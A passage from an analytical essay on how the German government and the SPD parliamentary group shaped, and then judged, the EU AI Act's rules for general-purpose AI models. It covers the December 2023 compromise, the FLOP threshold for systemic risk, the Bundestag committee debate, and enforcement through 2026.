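The party did have influence where one of its ministries took up a subject. The Labour Ministry, under the Social Democrat Hubertus Heil, also took part in the AI Act negotiations. Zorn asked its representative, Ana Dujić, about an "opening clause" for labour law, which would let member states set their own rules on AI at work. She said the clause had been in the German negotiators' instructions for months and that the government had never disagreed about it. Parliament supported it too.

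The group had less success with independent checks of high-risk systems, which it had demanded since 2022. On 15 November, the Left asked whether the government still opposed mandatory outside testing before such systems reached the market. Christmann said that it did and saw no need for change. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the opening clause was easier to win because nobody in the government objected to it. But foundation models were more like the testing case, because the leading ministries had a view of their own and no SPD ministry is known to have argued for another.

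Under Article 23 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the Bundestag can also adopt an opinion on EU legislation that the government must take into account when it negotiates. The Left had drafted its motion as such an opinion. The SPD could not have passed one on its own, and parties in a German coalition rarely vote against each other. An SPD motion for binding rules would have exposed a split with the FDP during the negotiations.

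Despite these limits, the SPD shared responsibility for the joint paper. It held the chancellery, and its ministers belonged to the government that coordinated the paper. Those ministers either agreed with it or let it through, whatever the group's rapporteurs would have preferred.

### The press releases after the deal

The group has no known press releases on the AI Act between those of 14 June and 10 December 2023. Two days after the deal, Marvi and Zorn commented on foundation models by name in SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023). They noted that the negotiators had dropped self-commitment for model developers and agreed on stricter rules for models with systemic risk. They wrote that this would protect fundamental rights, strengthen trust in the technology and support innovation in Europe. They also welcomed clear responsibilities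 along the value chain and the decision not to classify all generative AI as high-risk.

They did not mention that Germany had proposed the self-commitment. It is easy for a governing party to praise a finished compromise, so the release alone would be weak evidence of what the two had wanted in November. It is stronger evidence because Marvi had already welcomed binding rules in June, when Parliament's text was still only one side's position in the talks. But neither of them is known to have publicly criticized the joint paper between its release and the deal. They may have objected inside the coalition, as Zorn's remark about working through the government would suggest, or kept quiet to avoid a dispute with their partners.

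On 2 February 2024, the day the member states voted on the final text, Marvi and Zorn said they were relieved that the government was now united in supporting it. Their press release, SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024), contains nothing on foundation models. They said it would be disastrous to abandon the results of years of negotiation, then discussed the decisions still left to Germany, namely who would supervise the Act and whether to add national protections at work and against biometric identification.

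## The December 2023 compromise compared with the German proposal

In the deal of 8 December 2023, the negotiators agreed that the AI Act would impose duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and they kept the tiers that Germany, France and Italy had opposed. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they meet these duties, but the code does not replace the duties.

### Duties for all general-purpose models

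According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, every provider of such a model must:

- document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluation found, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for rightholders who have reserved their rights;
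- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

Apart from the copyright policy, these are duties to document and disclose, much lighter than those in Parliament's Article 28b. The presidency's draft of 28 November still contained a separate duty to evaluate the model. The final article requires the developer of an ordinary model to document its tests but sets no standard for how thorough they should be.

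Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use, are exempt from the two documentation duties. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### The threshold for systemic risk

Stricter duties apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate of this figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to run the model and four more to calculate how the parameters should change.

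For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first model is below the threshold and the second is at almost four times the threshold. The smaller model would also cross it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, so the number of parameters alone does not determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

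The presidency's draft of 28 November had set the threshold at 10²⁶. The final threshold is a tenth of that, and therefore stricter. Brantner told the digital committee on 13 December that, according to the government's information, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini exceeded the final threshold. Neither model reaches the threshold in the draft.

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier by its own decision. Springlex's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data among the criteria. The European Commission also names capability tests, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The November draft would have presumed that a model with 10,000 registered business users belonged in the upper tier. Now the Commission has to decide, which is better for a European developer with many customers and a moderately capable model.

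Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out. Their remaining duties are to report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks.

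### The Act and the joint paper side by side

| | Joint paper | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Codes of conduct instead of statutory duties | Statutory duties, with codes of practice as one way to show compliance |
| Model cards | One for each foundation model | Documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model, with an open-source exception |
| Sanctions | None at first; possible later after repeated breaches and an impact assessment | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
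| Oversight | A governance body that could check the cards | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents, test models and order changes |
| Smaller developers | The same code for everyone | Basic duties for everyone, extra duties only for models with systemic risk |

The three governments came closest to their aim on model cards. The documentation that the Act requires contains much the same information as the cards they proposed, including the model's capabilities, limits and test results. Their proposal was stricter than the Act on open-source models, because they wanted a card for every foundation model, while the Act makes an exception for open-source ones. Brantner told the committee that the German government was critical of this exception.

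The governments lost most clearly on sanctions. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives it misleading information or refuses access to a model. In the earlier example of a developer that leaves failed bias tests off its model card, the small company that relied on the card could now complain to the Commission. The Commission could demand the test results, examine the model and impose a fine, but it would first have to hear the developer, a safeguard the governments had not described. As in the governments' proposal, the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build on a model, not for a job applicant whom the tool has rejected.

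The tiers spare most smaller developers the expensive duties, but the ceiling on fines is less favourable to them. The ceiling is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover of up to €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 per cent of it. However, fines must be proportionate, and the Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made in a code.

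A developer that follows neither a code nor an official European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. This gives developers a practical reason to join a code, an incentive that the three governments' proposal lacked.

### The dispute in the digital committee

The digital committee discussed the deal on 13 December, when nobody in the room officially had the complete text. According to the Bundestag transcript, Zimmermann spoke at the start about speaking times and a budget procedure, but did not speak in the debate on the AI Act.

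In the first question, Marvi recalled that France, Germany and Italy, in their initiative, had at first not wanted foundation models in the Act, and asked how the government judged the outcome. Brantner replied that Germany had only wanted codes for the smaller models and that the negotiators had adopted this part.

Marvi's description fits the joint paper better, and Brantner's account of the outcome is too generous to the government. The law imposes duties on developers of smaller models whether or not they join a code of practice, and developers in the upper tier can also join codes.

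Brandl told Brantner that much of the paper had apparently not made it into the result. Brantner disagreed, saying the paper had made "a very noticeable difference" compared with where Parliament and the Council had started. Earlier, she had told Barbara Benkstein of the AfD that the outcome on foundation models was very close to what Germany had proposed, and that the government had feared a worse one.

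Brandl was right about the text, since the governments got roughly what they wanted on only one of the five points in the table. Brantner was also right that ordinary models ended up with far lighter duties than Parliament had demanded, but this does not show that the paper was the cause. Parliament had already given up uniform rules in October, before the paper existed. The three states' objections of 9 November probably mattered more, because the Commission circulated weaker duties ten days later. After 28 November, the separate duty to evaluate ordinary models disappeared, but the threshold for the upper tier became stricter.

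Near the end of the debate, Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry made the more modest claim that the initiative had led to less regulation in one area than Parliament in particular had originally planned. This is easier to defend, although it too credits the initiative with concessions that Parliament had already partly made.

Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU called the deal the "worst of both worlds" because it permitted an infrastructure for biometric surveillance and imposed bureaucracy on foundation models. He asked whether developers would have to deposit trade secrets such as data, algorithms and model weights with the Commission. The officials could not answer definitively without the text. Under the final Act, developers must provide documentation on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. There is no general duty to deposit weights, but the Commission can demand access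 to a model to evaluate it. Jarzombek's complaint about bureaucracy applies more to the upper tier than the lower one, and his own group had wanted documentation duties for the largest developers.

Brantner replied to him that foundation models faced only transparency duties, applied through codes and later through standards, and that this was "exactly the proposal" Germany had made. This is roughly true of the content of the duties for ordinary models, but not of their legal force or of the rules for models with systemic risk.

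Marvi also doubted that computation was the right measure, given the trend towards smaller models, and asked about using user numbers instead. His doubt was reasonable, because the threshold can cover a small model trained for longer but misses one that becomes more capable through better methods. Brantner replied that other criteria could count too and that the threshold could change over time. She told Funke-Kaiser that changing it would not need another trilogue. The Act does let the Commission amend the threshold by itself, but the official text of July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP.

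Marvi and Zorn had left for the Finance Committee before Brandl began his questions, so neither SPD rapporteur heard the exchange about the paper's effect. At the end, Benkstein asked whether the government had resolved the ill feeling the initiative had caused. Evelyn Graß of the Economy Ministry said she did not know what ill feeling Benkstein meant. Her answer was surprising, since Parliament's negotiators had walked out a month earlier. Benkstein then asked why Germany had expressed scepticism so late. Meyer-Cabri said the government had always supported an AI Act with rules but did not explain the timing.

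### Hacker, Bitkom and Germany's vote

In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) called the rules for foundation models a step in the right direction but the minimum standards "extremely toothless". He wanted every developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, secure them against attack and have a system for preventing illegal output. Like Wachter, he wanted to fix faults at the source, which he considered cheaper.

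He also wanted to lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP so that the upper tier would include models such as GPT-3.5 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. By the estimate above, a model with only about 11 billion parameters would now reach that level if trained on 15 trillion tokens, so his threshold would cover many models that are far from the most advanced. His case for basic security duties is stronger because it does not depend on where the upper tier begins.

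Bitkom (2023) objected from the other side. Its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, complained that the EU was now regulating general-purpose models as a technology, regardless of their use. He welcomed codes of practice as a form of mandatory self-regulation but said that they covered only a small part of the requirements and that the law rigidly fixed the rest. Bitkom had backed the joint paper, so its disappointment supports Brandl's reading over Brantner's. But Rohleder exaggerated the rigidity, because codes can cover the duties of both tiers, and the Commission can update the threshold and what the documentation must contain without a new law.

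Germany and the other member states approved the final text unanimously on 2 February 2024. The vote is only weak evidence that the government was satisfied with the rules for models. Meyer-Cabri had told the committee that Parliament's last chance to adopt the Act before the European election would be in April, and German opposition at that stage could have endangered the whole law.

### From the code of practice to enforcement

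The Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission received the finished code of practice in July 2025. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that nearly 1,000 participants had contributed. The code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The three governments had wanted a code that followed best practice among developers, but this one came out of a much wider process and was meant to spell out duties that were already law.

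Aleph Alpha and Mistral both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, as did OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while Meta refused. The two European companies' decision to sign counts against the fear that European developers could not live with rules of this kind. It does not show that they had come to like the law, since signing is probably the easiest way to prove compliance.

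The duties for models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes talks with developers as its first choice and says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code. If talks fail, it can fine a developer, order it to reduce risks or have a model withdrawn from the market.

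It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough staff for this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030. In July 2026 EU legislators added a clause saying the office should have adequate resources, but they left the amount to the normal budget procedure.

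That clause is part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. The legislators also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it "general validity" across the EU. Hacker had called this power "an excellent development" in 2023, and it was the closest the Act came to an officially binding code. The legislators considered it unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a developer complies. The Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers can rely on a code it finds adequate.

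The omnibus left the duties for models in place but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and national authorities were late. Most of these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The three governments had wanted the reverse. For now, the Commission can fine the developer of a model, but the main requirements for a high-risk tool built on that model do not apply.

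Germany has since decided who will supervise those applications. Zorn had raised the question on 13 December 2023 and urged a quick decision, and Brantner agreed that speed mattered. The Bundestag passed the implementing law on 11 June 2026, and it entered into force on 29 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The law gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The internet industry association eco (2026) welcomed that choice but criticised the agency's coordination centre because it cannot instruct other authorities, which could lead to inconsistent enforcement across Germany. The agency will have little say over the models themselves, because the Commission alone supervises them.
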